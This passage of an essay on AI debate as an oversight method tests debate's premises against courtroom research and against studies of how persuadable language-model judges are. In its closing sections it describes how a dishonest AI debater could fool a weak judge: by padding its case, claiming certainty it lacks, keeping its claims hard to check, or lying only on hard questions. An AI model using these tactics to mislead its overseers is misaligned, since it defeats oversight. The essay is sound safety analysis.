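Alternatively, ε could be a share of the questions that the debaters actually produce. Researchers can observe those questions once training is over, but they would not know how often the judge gets them wrong, since past accuracy on ordinary questions is no guide and many of the debaters' questions will have no known answer. Another reader asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment in that case. Irving replied that a team of experts with more time can sometimes supply better answers to compare with the judge's. Failing that, he said, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work and then lower it a little. He did not think much of this option, which would set ε near the highest value that still allows useful work and leave the judge's real error rate unknown.

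## Whether a better lawyer changes the verdict

A judge's error rate is hard to measure, but researchers can more easily measure persuadability, which is how much the judge's decisions depend on who is arguing. Persuadability bears on the first two premises, that evidence outweighs presentation and that added skill helps the true side at least as much as the false one.

Comparing famous lawyers with obscure ones doesn't show whether skill changes verdicts, because clients and lawyers choose each other. A lawyer may win often by being good or by taking easy cases. By contrast, Shinall (2010), in *Slipping Away from Justice*, pointed out that prosecutors' offices may give the weakest cases to their most experienced people. Several American courts avoid most of these problems by assigning cases to lawyers in rotation when defendants cannot afford to pay.

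### Lawyers by rota

Since April 1993, the Philadelphia courts have assigned every fifth murder defendant who cannot afford a lawyer to salaried public defenders. The other four get private lawyers, whom trial judges appoint and the county pays by the case. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, Anderson and Heaton (2012) collected records on 3,412 people charged with murder between 1994 and 2005 and analysed 3,157 of them, leaving out mainly those who could afford a lawyer. They estimated that, compared with an appointed private lawyer, a public defender cut the murder conviction rate by 19%, the chance of a life sentence by 62% and the expected time in prison by 24%.

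| Outcome | Rota gave a private lawyer | Rota gave a public defender | Estimated effect of having a public defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 79.2% | 4 points lower (not significant) |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% | 11 points lower |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% | 16 points lower |
| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 38.4% | 21 points higher |

The estimated effects are larger than the gaps between the two groups because many defendants changed lawyers after the draw. Some found the money to hire their own, and the public defenders had to give up others because of a conflict of interest, such as having once represented a witness. By the formal arraignment, an early hearing on the charges, only 59.2% of the defendants assigned to public defenders in the draw still had one, while 15.5% of the rest had gained one. The draw therefore changed the type of lawyer for only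 about 44 defendants in 100. Anderson and Heaton divided each gap by 0.44 to estimate the effect of actually having a public defender. For life sentences, the gap of 6.7 points becomes 15.3, or 16.1 after adjustment for factors such as the defendant's age, record and charges.

The evidence for a fall in murder convictions is much weaker. Dividing the 2.2-point gap by 0.44 gives about 5 points, which chance could easily produce. The estimate reaches 11 points only after the adjustments, and Anderson and Heaton noted that it would not remain statistically significant after a standard correction for the number of outcomes they tested. The effect on life sentences would remain significant after that correction.

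They also ignored the rota and compared defendants by the lawyer they ended up with, adjusting for the same characteristics. The effect on life sentences shrank to 5 points, and the effect on murder convictions disappeared. Older studies that found little difference between types of lawyer mostly used this method, so they are weak evidence that lawyers don't matter.

Public defenders and private lawyers in Philadelphia differed in pay, support and incentives as well as in talent. *The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) instead compared lawyers within a single office, the public defender's office for the county that includes Las Vegas, which assigned felony cases to its lawyers at random. The study covered 76 lawyers and 11,866 cases that began between 2003 and 2005. Clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability were 14 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than clients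 of one at the 10th, and their expected sentences were 1.2 months shorter. Clients of a lawyer with ten years in the office served 17% less time on average than clients of a first-year lawyer. The rank of the lawyer's law school made no detectable difference. A companion paper, *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment* (Abrams and Yoon, 2008), found that adding the lawyer's identity to a statistical model that predicted sentence length from the case and the defendant doubled the model's explanatory power.

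Random assignment makes cases similar only on average. Shem-Tov's *Make or Buy?* came closer to holding the evidence constant by comparing San Francisco co-defendants in the same case who had different types of lawyer. Public defenders reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22% and the length of prison sentences by 10%.

Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026), in *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, studied 180 private lawyers whom the Texas county around Austin appointed from a rotating list. The lawyers handled 20,895 misdemeanour charges from 2013 to 2022. Misdemeanours are lesser offences that can still lead to jail. The researchers first predicted each charge's chance of dismissal from the type of offence, the defendant's age, sex and record, and the court and month. They then scored each lawyer by the average difference between the actual results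 and these predictions. When they examined a month's cases, they left that month out of the score, so that no case counted towards the score used to explain its outcome. They also moved the scores of lawyers with fewer cases closer to the average, because luck can affect those scores more.

A lawyer one standard deviation above the mean, better than about five in six colleagues, won 2.4 more dismissals per 100 charges, on a base of about 53. A lawyer at the 90th percentile won six more per 100 than one at the 10th. The effect on jail was smaller, about 0.8 points per standard deviation. Better lawyers in this sample had less experience, the opposite of the Las Vegas result. Race, experience and law school together explained only 8% of the variation in quality, so a lawyer's experience and law school are a poor guide to how good the lawyer is.

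### Bargains, investigations and missing opponents

None of these studies shows a fact-finder choosing the worse argument because it sounded better. Many of the cases never reached a fact-finder because they ended in a plea bargain, in which the defendant admits guilt in return for a lesser charge or sentence.

In Philadelphia, public defenders' clients pleaded guilty far more often than private lawyers' clients, but were about as likely to be convicted of something. Anderson and Heaton suggested that public defenders persuaded more clients to plead guilty to a lesser charge to avoid a murder conviction and a life sentence. Private lawyers' clients went to trial more often, but won few extra acquittals to make up for the plea bargains they had passed up.

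Public defenders may also have been better in the courtroom. Going by the table, courts convicted about 72% of the defendants who had drawn private lawyers and did not plead guilty, and about 66% of those who had drawn public defenders. But about ten more defendants in every hundred pleaded guilty in the second group. If all ten would have lost at trial, removing them would lower the conviction rate among the rest from 72% to 68%, even if nobody argued any better. Good advice about which cases to fight could therefore explain about three quarters of the difference. Anderson and Heaton could not separate the effect of such advice from that of courtroom skill. In 89 cases with two defendants, one with each type of lawyer, they found that 25 of the public defenders' clients were cleared of all charges, compared with 16 of the private lawyers' clients. But that comparison goes by the lawyer each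 defendant actually had, so the two groups of clients may have differed in ways the rota would have evened out.

Their interviews with twenty lawyers and trial judges suggested a more ordinary cause, that private lawyers prepared less. One private lawyer told the researchers that time with the client was "highly overrated". The county paid private lawyers a flat $1,333 to prepare a murder case that ended before trial and $2,000 for one that went to trial, plus up to $400 for each day in court, so extra preparation earned them nothing. They also had to ask a trial judge for money to hire an expert, and some depended on trial judges for their next appointment. Public defenders worked in pairs and had investigators and some funding of their own for experts.

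If one side has hardly prepared, the fact-finder is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy, who hears only one side. Giving the defendant a prepared lawyer adds an opponent. The Philadelphia results may therefore be better evidence that a competent reply helps than that eloquence misleads, and they would be a poor guide to a debate in which both sides have prepared equally well. The Las Vegas comparison is closer to such a debate because the lawyers shared an employer and a budget, but Abrams and Yoon found signs that differences in plea bargaining explained part of the gap.

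The Texas evidence also suggests that the effect of lawyer quality arises outside the courtroom. Mikdash and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in lawyer quality raised the dismissal rate by 4 percentage points for Black defendants and 2 for White defendants. The extra gain that Black defendants got from lawyers in the top tenth came from dismissals before trial, which the researchers took to involve dealings with prosecutors. They found little sign that trial judges or jurors were responsible. The top lawyers did not file noticeably more motions for Black clients than for White ones, or take more of their cases to trial.

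This extra gain was concentrated in charges that are hard to prove. Some of these require proof of intent, such as making a false report, and others call for a subjective judgement, such as disorderly conduct. On such charges, a top lawyer raised the chance of dismissal by 15 percentage points more for Black defendants than for White ones. On charges where the evidence is usually plain, such as drug possession or driving with an invalid licence, the researchers could not distinguish the difference from zero. This would fit the view that a lawyer's skill matters mostly where the evidence is open to dispute. But the test covered only the difference in how much top lawyers help Black and White defendants, and Mikdash and colleagues did not report whether lawyer quality in general matters more for ambiguous charges.

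As usual with real cases, nobody knows whether the extra dismissals were correct. A good lawyer may persuade a prosecutor to drop a weak charge, or may make a sound one too much trouble to pursue, and both would count towards the 2.4 points.

 

### Skill at the trial itself

Researchers have had more trouble finding an effect of skill on verdicts. In 1986 the psychologists Daniel Linz, Steven Penrod and Elaine McDonald sent undergraduates to watch fifty trials and rate how articulate, enthusiastic and informative each lawyer was. Jurors and the lawyers themselves filled in similar forms. According to Shinall, prosecutors rated themselves much as the jurors did, defence lawyers greatly overrated themselves, and none of the ratings predicted the verdict.

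Fifty trials are too few to show that skill has no effect. Suppose the better lawyers appeared in 25 of the trials and raised the conviction rate from 65% to 80%. A standard significance test would miss that difference more than three times in four. Linz and his colleagues also suspected that their sample was too small.

Shinall's own analysis used newer data and defined skill as what a lawyer brings to court regardless of the strength of the case, including rhetoric, tactics and knowledge of the law. More skilful prosecutors won more convictions, but defence lawyers' skill had no significant effect on verdicts or sentences. If offices do give their best prosecutors the weakest cases, the true effect of prosecutors' skill would be larger than the analysis found.

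The imbalance may exist because the prosecution has to prove its case. A prosecutor who fails to connect the evidence can lose a sound case, but a defendant with a poor lawyer may still benefit from gaps in the prosecution's case that the jury can see for itself. If most defendants who reach trial are guilty, prosecutors' skill would usually help the side that is right, as the second premise requires. The same skill would also help convict innocent defendants, and Shinall's data could not show how often that happened.

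Another approach is to compare the jury's verdict with the one an experienced professional, the trial judge, would have given in the same case. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel did this in *The American Jury* (1966), using questionnaires from judges in more than 3,500 trials in the 1950s. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated part of the work with more than 300 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Each judge wrote down the verdict they would have given before the jury returned. Judge and jury agreed in over 70% of cases, about the same rate as half a century earlier. When they disagreed, the jury had usually acquitted someone the judge would have convicted.

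Kalven and Zeisel traced most disagreements between judge and jury to different readings of the evidence or the reasonable-doubt standard, jurors' feelings about the defendant, and jurors' objections to the law. They considered a mismatch in the lawyers' quality only a minor factor. If eloquence often swayed juries but not trial judges, unequal lawyers should have explained more of the disagreement.

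This gives some support to the first premise, but the evidence has three weaknesses. Kalven and Zeisel relied on trial judges to explain what had swayed the jurors, and a trial judge may not notice that a lawyer's manner made the evidence look stronger. More importantly, the trial judge and the jury heard the same lawyers, so a lawyer who misled both would have produced agreement. The agreement rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because two people who each convicted at random in 70% of cases would still agree 58% of the time.

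Eisenberg and colleagues improved on the earlier study by asking jurors as well as trial judges how strong the evidence was. Trial judges convicted more often than juries when the evidence was of medium strength, whichever group rated it. But when the trial judge thought the prosecution's evidence was weak, the judge was more likely than the jury to acquit. Neither complex evidence nor complex law explained much of the disagreement. This is mildly encouraging for weak judges, since jurors who could not follow a case might be expected to disagree with the trial judge most often in complicated cases.

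Kalven and Zeisel also had a theory, described in *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010), that close evidence "liberates" jurors from the law and lets them act on other values. The same may apply to a lawyer's skill, which would have little effect when the evidence is one-sided and much more when it is balanced. That would be only partly reassuring for AI debate, because a trained debater with the weaker case has a strong incentive to make the evidence look balanced.

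### AI judges and stronger AI advocates

With AI models, researchers can have advocates of different ability argue both sides of the same case hundreds of times, which no court can do. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, did this with fifteen real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in every appeal, which they took as a sign that competent experts could disagree about the answer.

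OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, instructed to be as convincing as possible while staying faithful to the facts. The advocates saw the facts and the legal question, and for half of the arguments they also saw a summary of the arguments from the real case. This gave 1,200 arguments in all. In each of about 24,000 trials, Suttle and Lillis drew a case at random, took one argument for each side from two different advocates, and asked a judge model who should win. They tested twenty judge set-ups, some of which were the same model with more or less time to reason.

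Each advocate was equally likely to have the better or the worse side of a case, so the merits should cancel out over many trials. Against a judge who ignored the arguments, each advocate would win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured persuadability by the distance from that result:

*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of wins for the two advocates, and *n* is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100 and the other wins 25, *p* is 50/200, or 0.25. The value of *p* ranges from 0, when the advocates split the trials evenly, to 0.5, when one advocate always wins. The stronger advocate's share of wins is ½ + *p*.

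The formula doesn't depend on which advocate did better, so chance alone raises the score above zero. With about 100 trials for each pair of advocates, a judge who decided by coin toss would score about 0.04 on average.

Every judge set-up was persuadable to a statistically significant degree. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, *p* ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. The large models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were among the less persuadable judges, but they still ruled for the strongest advocate over the weakest in 66% to 79% of trials.

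In most set-ups, the judge significantly favoured one party in more than half of the cases, whoever argued for it, and in one set-up it did so in 93% of them. So even in cases that had divided appeal courts, the outcome depended partly on the facts and the law, or at least on the judge model's view of them, and not just on which side had the better writer.

### When a low score is a bad sign

A judge model can get a low score for persuadability either because it has formed a sound view of the case that a clever argument doesn't shift, or because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one and so chooses almost at random. Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests to tell which was happening. In one, they swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, which should make no difference. In the other, they asked the judge model to decide without any arguments, then gave it a single argument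 for the side it had decided against.

| Judge model | Stronger advocate's average share of wins | Decision changed when the order was reversed | Decision changed by a single opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 60% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 62% | 35% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning | 70% | 27% | 82% |
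| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |

By the main measure, GPT-5 nano was the least persuadable judge, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 close behind. But GPT-5 nano changed its decision in 58% of trials when only the order changed, more often than if it had tossed a coin. It also gave way to a single opposing argument 82% of the time. When it heard two arguments, it probably found them equally convincing, which made it look independent. A developer who chose AI debate judges for low persuadability could end up with the worst one available.

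Reversing the order of the parties changed at least 11% of decisions for every judge set-up. Eight of the twenty set-ups significantly favoured one position, either first or second. The remaining changes had no consistent direction, which makes them less useful to a debater. Running each debate in both orders would expose either problem but would require a second trial.

The one-sided test also supports debate in one respect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of cases when it saw only the opposing argument, but in 55% when the conversation also included its own earlier answer and the argument came as the user's reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the person they are talking to. In a debate, the two advocates contradict each other, so the model has no single user to agree with. A consultant is alone with the judge and could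 benefit from sycophancy every time.

### Better law or better prose

A judge should be open to some kinds of persuasion. An advocate who wins by raising a legal point that nobody else noticed may improve the decision, while one who wins by smoother prose adds nothing to it. To try to find out which was happening, Suttle and Lillis gave weaker advocates the arguments from the real case. This should have helped those advocates catch up if their problem was missing content.

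Having the real arguments helped a little. When two copies of the same advocate argued against each other, the one with the real arguments won more often in all eight match-ups, although only one result was significant on its own. GPT-4o, the weakest advocate, gained more from them than GPT-5.1 did. Models were also less persuadable on Irish cases than on American ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. They probably know less Irish law, so they may have been worse at recognising a good legal point. Both results suggest that content mattered, but Suttle and Lillis could not say how much of the effect it explained.

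Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and picked the argument in each pair that was more likely to persuade a court. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did, but neither ranked GPT-4o lowest, although the judge models consistently found it the least persuasive. The graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, so their judgments are an unreliable standard. Still, the judge models may have been responding to something that trained people don't value.

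The number of arguments may be one such feature. All four set-ups of Alibaba's Qwen models favoured the advocate who made more separate points, in one case by 59% to 41%. Gemini 3 Pro favoured the advocate who made fewer, by up to 57% to 43%. These are correlations, and the counts came from another AI model whose labels matched human ones only moderately well. If the correlations hold up, they make judge hacking possible, because training would reward advocates for padding their case before a Qwen judge and for being brief before Gemini.

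Suttle and Lillis chose cases with no agreed right answer, so their results cannot show whether stronger advocates made decisions better or worse. When the merits are evenly balanced, letting the better argument decide the case is not obviously a mistake. The judge models were probably also easier to persuade on these cases than they would be on questions with clear answers. The experiment is good evidence that skill changes decisions on hard questions, but it does not test the second premise. Testing it would require the same advocates to argue for answers known to be right and for answers known to be wrong.

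The gap in skill was large even though nobody had trained these advocates to win before these judges. The weakest, GPT-4o, is an earlier model from the same company as the strongest, GPT-5.1. Debates between copies of one model avoid such a mismatch, but the judge still faces stronger debaters with every round of training. If the new version beats the old one nine times in ten, the developer will know that it is more persuasive, but not whether it is more truthful.

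## How judges weigh confidence, credentials and demeanour

The third premise of AI debate is that the cues a weak judge relies on, such as a speaker's confidence, credentials and manner, indicate whether the speaker is right. Eyewitness research tests this unusually well because psychologists can stage a crime, record which witnesses pick out the right person, and then see which ones mock jurors believe. Most of the mistaken witnesses in these experiments are sincere, so they are more like a debater that believes its wrong answer than one that is lying.

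### Jurors and mistaken witnesses

In 1979 the psychologists Wells, Lindsay and Ferguson staged a crime in front of 127 students and asked them to pick the culprit out of six photographs. According to *Mistaken identification* (Cutler and Penrod, 1995), they then questioned 24 witnesses who had chosen correctly and 18 who had chosen wrongly, while 201 other students acted as jurors. When the questions were neutral, 76% of jurors believed the accurate witnesses and 86% believed the mistaken ones. When the questions were leading, as they usually are in cross-examination, the figures were 84% and 73%. With equal numbers of accurate and mistaken witnesses, jurors would have been right about 45% of the time after neutral questions and 56% after leading ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

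The jurors relied heavily on the witness's confidence. It had a correlation of 0.53 with whether a juror believed the witness, but only 0.05 with whether the juror was right, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

Lindsay, Wells and O'Connor repeated the exercise in 1989 in a real courtroom in Ontario, where lawyers for both sides questioned the witnesses. Jurors convicted 68% of the time after an accurate identification and 70% after a mistaken one. Lawyers with an average of twelve years' experience made no more difference than advanced law students.

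In another experiment, Lindsay, Wells and Rumpel (1981) varied how well witnesses could see the thief by changing how long he was in view, whether he wore a disguise and whether he spoke to them.

| View of the thief | Identifications that were correct | Jurors believing a confident witness | Jurors believing an unsure witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 33% | 76% | 47% |
| Moderate | 50% | 76% | 54% |
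| Good | 74% | 78% | 76% |

Jurors considered how well the witness had been able to see when the witness was unsure, but ignored this information when the witness was confident. The lack of a better cue therefore does not fully explain the problem.

Cutler and Penrod found much the same in an experiment they published with Hedy Dexter in 1990. They showed 321 students and 129 former jurors a videotaped trial for the armed robbery of a liquor store, changing ten details of the evidence between versions. Several of these are known to affect how reliable an identification is, including a disguise, a visible gun, a delay before the line-up (the row of people or photographs from which a witness picks) and unfair instructions to the witness. None moved the overall conviction rate by more than two percentage points. But 67% of jurors convicted when the witness said she was 100% sure, and 60% when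 she said she was 80% sure.

The jurors had noticed the other evidence. For example, 97% remembered whether the line-up took place two days or two weeks after the robbery. Former jurors gave confidence about the same weight as students did. They also convicted more often when the robber pointed a gun at the witness than when he kept it hidden (66% against 54%), although a visible gun tends to make identifications less accurate.

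Seven points is a modest effect, and it does not mean that confidence decides most cases. A juror can also find a witness more believable and still return the same verdict, because the rest of the case is too weak or too strong for that to change it. The meta-analysis *Eyewitness confidence and mock juror decisions of guilt* (Slane and Dodson, 2022) treated verdicts, ratings of guilt and belief in the identification as separate outcomes. Belief in the identification is probably the one that corresponds to an AI debate, because the judge there has no standard of proof and has to pick the more believable side.

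### When confidence does predict accuracy

Trust in confident witnesses used to be widespread. In surveys by Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989), 56% of jurors, 73% of police officers and 75% of prosecutors thought that more confident eyewitnesses were more accurate, though only 40% of defence lawyers did. The United States Supreme Court had endorsed this view in 1972. Psychologists spent the following decades arguing against it, and some American courts now tell jurors to give confidence little weight. Wells, who had helped run the 1979 experiment, concluded with Wixted in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (2017) that this correction had gone too far.

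Part of the disagreement was about statistics. Early studies usually found correlations between confidence and accuracy of 0 to 0.2, which looks like almost no relationship, but the correlation can be this low even when confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose half of all witnesses say they are 70% sure and are right 70% of the time, while the other half say 80% and are right 80% of the time. The correlation is only 0.12 because the two groups are so similar. A juror wants to know how often a witness with a given level of confidence is right, which the correlation does not measure.

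Wixted and Wells therefore reanalysed the experiments to calculate accuracy at each level of confidence. They counted only identifications of the suspect, since the police already know that the other people in a line-up are innocent. Across 15 experiments with comparable scales, witnesses who reported 0 to 20% confidence were right 63.7% of the time, and those who reported 90 to 100% were right 97.1% of the time.

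These figures apply to a witness's first identification in a well-run line-up. Such a line-up has one suspect, who does not stand out from the others. The officer running it does not know who the suspect is, and warns the witness that the culprit may be absent. The witness says how confident they are immediately, before anyone can comment on the choice.

By the time of a trial, the witness has often had months of contact with police and lawyers. Jennifer Thompson, who was raped in North Carolina in the 1980s, looked at a set of photographs for nearly five minutes before saying of Ronald Cotton, "I think this is the guy". The police encouraged her, and at the trial in 1985 she was certain. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. Years later Thompson remembered being completely confident from the start. Wixted and Wells report that in most cases where DNA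 later cleared a person who had been mistakenly identified, the witness was hesitant at first and confident at trial.

In experiments, a remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect" raises a mistaken witness's confidence by about one standard deviation and an accurate witness's by less. It also changes witnesses' memory of how confident they were before they heard it. In a study by Luus and Wells, witnesses who had all picked the wrong person rated their confidence at 6.9 out of 10 on average. The average was 8.8 among those who heard that another witness had picked the same person, and 3.6 among those who heard that the other witness had said the culprit was not there. Mock jurors' ratings of the witnesses' accuracy rose and fell in the same way.

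Preparation for trial can have a similar effect. Wells, Ferguson and Lindsay (1981) warned some witnesses that a hostile lawyer would look for inconsistencies, and told them to prepare. On a seven-point scale, this raised the average confidence of mistaken witnesses from 3.8 to 6.1, while accurate witnesses stayed at about 5.3. The share of jurors who believed the witnesses rose from 44% to 73% for mistaken witnesses, but only from 40% to 45% for accurate ones. If half the witnesses were mistaken, preparation would have lowered jurors' accuracy from 48% to 36%. The exact figures are uncertain, because there were only 38 witnesses and the overall effect on belief narrowly missed statistical significance. Still, the result goes against the second premise, since preparation helped mistaken witnesses more than accurate ones, who were already fairly confident and had less to gain.

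Even a witness's first statement is a poor guide when the wrong person looks very like the right one. In one study that Wixted and Wells reanalysed, the innocent suspect's photograph was a slightly altered picture of the culprit, and highly confident witnesses were right only about 70% of the time. A wrong answer in a debate may be similarly hard to tell from the right one, because a debater that can choose its answer has an incentive to pick the falsehood that looks most like the truth.

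### A confident witness caught in an error

Jurors do not always reward confidence. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error hurts a witness's credibility more when the witness was sure about it. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes their two experiments. In the first, 48 students read a transcript about a campus theft. They found the witness more credible when she was absolutely sure than when she admitted some doubt. But when she turned out to be wrong by an hour and a half about when the thief had left the room, they found the confident version less credible. In the second, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an unsure one, and at first preferred the confident one. They changed their preference after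 learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain this by saying that people take a speaker's confidence as a sign of accuracy until they have evidence of how well that speaker's confidence matches the facts. This would be a sensible way for a juror to reason, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose there are two types of witness. Careful witnesses are right 95% of the time when they sound certain and 65% of the time when they hesitate. Bluffers sound certain about everything and are right half the time. Of the witnesses who sound certain throughout, half are careful and half are bluffers. A juror who hears a certain witness should therefore give her main claim this chance of being true:

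½ × 95% + ½ × 50% = 72.5%

A hesitant witness must be one of the careful ones, so her claim has a 65% chance. The confident witness is ahead.

Now each is caught in an error on some other point. A careful witness who sounds certain makes such an error 5% of the time, and a bluffer 50% of the time. The chance that the confident witness is careful falls from one half to 5/(5 + 50), or one in eleven. Her main claim now has this chance of being true:

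1/11 × 95% + 10/11 × 50% = 54%

After the error, the juror still gives the hesitant witness a 65% chance of being right, because the juror already expected her to be wrong about a third of the time when she hesitated.

This works only if someone establishes that a statement was false, the juror knows how sure the witness was about it, and errors on the points that have been checked are a guide to errors on the point in dispute. The last condition failed when Wells and Leippe (1981) questioned witnesses to a staged theft about minor details of the scene. For some witnesses, the questioner also pointed out each mistake. This cut the share of jurors who believed witnesses who had identified the thief correctly from 75% to 38%, but the share who believed witnesses who had identified the wrong person fell only from 71% to 58%. The jurors treated errors about details as a reason to doubt the identification,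 but in that study witnesses who remembered the details badly were slightly more likely to have identified the thief correctly, perhaps because they had been looking at his face.

### Credentials, detail and appearance

Jurors may not understand an expert witness well enough to notice a mistake. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, tested whether jurors then judge the expert instead of the testimony. They drew on a theory of persuasion in which people weigh the content of a message when they are willing and able to, and otherwise use shortcuts such as the speaker's status or the number of arguments. Jurors are presumably willing, so the researchers varied whether they were able to weigh the content.

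In the study, 54 adults watched an hour-long video of a man suing his employer, claiming that chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer. A biochemistry professor testified for him. The professor's credentials were highly prestigious in half of the versions and more modest in the other half, and he spoke either fairly plainly or in technical language. For example, he described liver disease and effects on other organs in animals either in everyday words or as "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the plain and technical versions conveyed the same information. The opposing expert always had excellent credentials and used technical language.

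Better credentials made a professor's testimony more persuasive to jurors only when it was complex. When jurors could follow the testimony, they relied mainly on its content.

The experiment was small, with 12 to 16 people in each condition, and left out cross-examination. It also kept the content the same, so it measured how persuadable jurors were and cannot show whether those who used credentials made worse decisions. Trusting the more distinguished of two experts is reasonable when you understand neither, but it gives a distinguished expert with a weak argument a reason to be hard to follow.

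Specific detail can work as a similar shortcut. Bell and Loftus (1989) had students read about a trial in which a witness said she had seen a boy buy either "a few store items" or a particular sweet and soft drink. Overall, more detail from the prosecution's witness raised the conviction rate from 21% to 33%, even when the details had nothing to do with the culprit. Students seemed to infer that a witness who remembered trivial things must also have remembered the culprit's face, an inference that research on eyewitnesses does not support.

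A person's appearance and manner, or demeanour, can also influence jurors. In a 1986 experiment, Lindsay and colleagues played 60 students a recording of a trial along with slides of the defendant. She was always the same woman, but her make-up, hair and clothes differed. 33% of students convicted her when she looked attractive, compared with 60% when she did not.

Courts value live testimony partly because they expect fact-finders to notice when a witness is lying. The mistaken witnesses in the 1979 experiment were honest, so even a perfect lie detector would not have helped jurors. The experiment on preparing witnesses is a closer test of whether jurors can read a witness's manner. Jurors thought that more than a third of the witnesses had been coached, but their suspicions were unrelated to which witnesses had been briefed. The briefing had made the mistaken witnesses sincerely more confident,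 and perhaps left nothing in their behaviour to notice.

### The same cues in AI debaters

Most AI debates take place in writing between copies of one model, which removes some of these cues and makes others much easier to fake.

| Cue | Survives in a written debate? | Can the wrong side use it? | What a debater's record could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice, face and dress | No | No | Nothing |
| Stated confidence | Yes | Yes, at no cost | How often its confident claims were true |
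| Credentials | Only between different models | Yes, especially if the argument is hard to follow | Its past accuracy on the subject |
| Specific detail | Yes | Yes, unless the judge can verify it | How many of its checked details were true |

The judge of an AI debate probably loses little by not seeing demeanour, since jurors seem to read it badly. Equal credentials remove another unreliable shortcut, but a judge who cannot follow the argument may rely on fluency or length instead. Detail is more useful in a debate than in Bell and Loftus's trial if the judge can verify it, as with exact quotations from a hidden story. Otherwise it is weak evidence, because a language model can invent a detail such as a soft drink as easily as it can report a true one.

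Stated confidence is the cue that training is most likely to make uninformative. An eyewitness making a first statement under good conditions has had no feedback and has little to gain by sounding certain, whereas an AI debater has had feedback on thousands of debates and gains by sounding certain whichever side it argues. If two debaters always claim to be 95% sure of opposite answers, they will be right half the time on average, so the judge learns nothing from the figure.

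A developer could try to get something like a first statement by asking the model the question before giving it a side, but two copies would usually give the same answer. The judge would learn only what the model says when asked directly, and if people could trust that answer, they would have little need for the debate.

Showing the judge a record of how often a debater's confident claims were true is more promising, because jurors did respond to evidence of calibration. Copies of one model share the same record, so the judge cannot use it to choose between them, but could use it to decide how much to discount the confidence of both. For example, if only 70% of the claims that the model called certain were true, the judge should give a new claim it calls certain about a 70% chance of being true, provided that the new debate is similar to the old ones.

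To tell the copies apart, someone has to check what each says in the current debate. Suppose that 95% of the honest debater's factual claims are true and 80% of the dishonest one's are, and that a checker tests ten claims from each. The checker will find more errors from the dishonest debater in about 76% of debates, fewer in 7%, and the same number in the rest. The error count would be a useful cue for a judge who could not follow the argument at all.

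A dishonest debater could make its record a less useful guide for the judge by making fewer claims that anyone can check, or by telling the truth about everything except the decisive point. It could also build a good record on easy questions and lie only on hard ones. Debate is meant for questions that people cannot easily check, so a record from questions they can check may be least reliable on the hard questions, where the judge needs it most.

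### Whether models argue better for what they believe

If debaters were more convincing when they believed their own side, and their beliefs were usually true, a judge would have a cue that is harder to fake. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested the first condition in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They started with 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, and asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for their view on each one five times, then again in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model was consistent. The models then debated one another, each arguing both positions, before a weaker judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

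All four were more persuasive when they argued for the position they had favoured beforehand, and the same was true in consultancy. Carro and colleagues took this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Another possible explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' opinions. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same position on a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models were arguing and which side each one had. Carro and colleagues thought that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. If most language models lean the same way on moral questions, a debater arguing for its own view will tend to win because the judge already held that view.

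A further result fits this explanation. The researchers gave another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments by the same debater on the same question, one for the position the debater believed and one against it. GPT-5-chat usually found the argument against the debater's belief clearer and more relevant, and found that it cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. Yet the debaters won more often when they argued for what they believed, which is easier to understand if much of the judge's decision depended on the position itself. A good test would use questions on which the judge and the debaters disagree. The questions would also need known answers, since the study used opinions and could not measure whether the judge was right.

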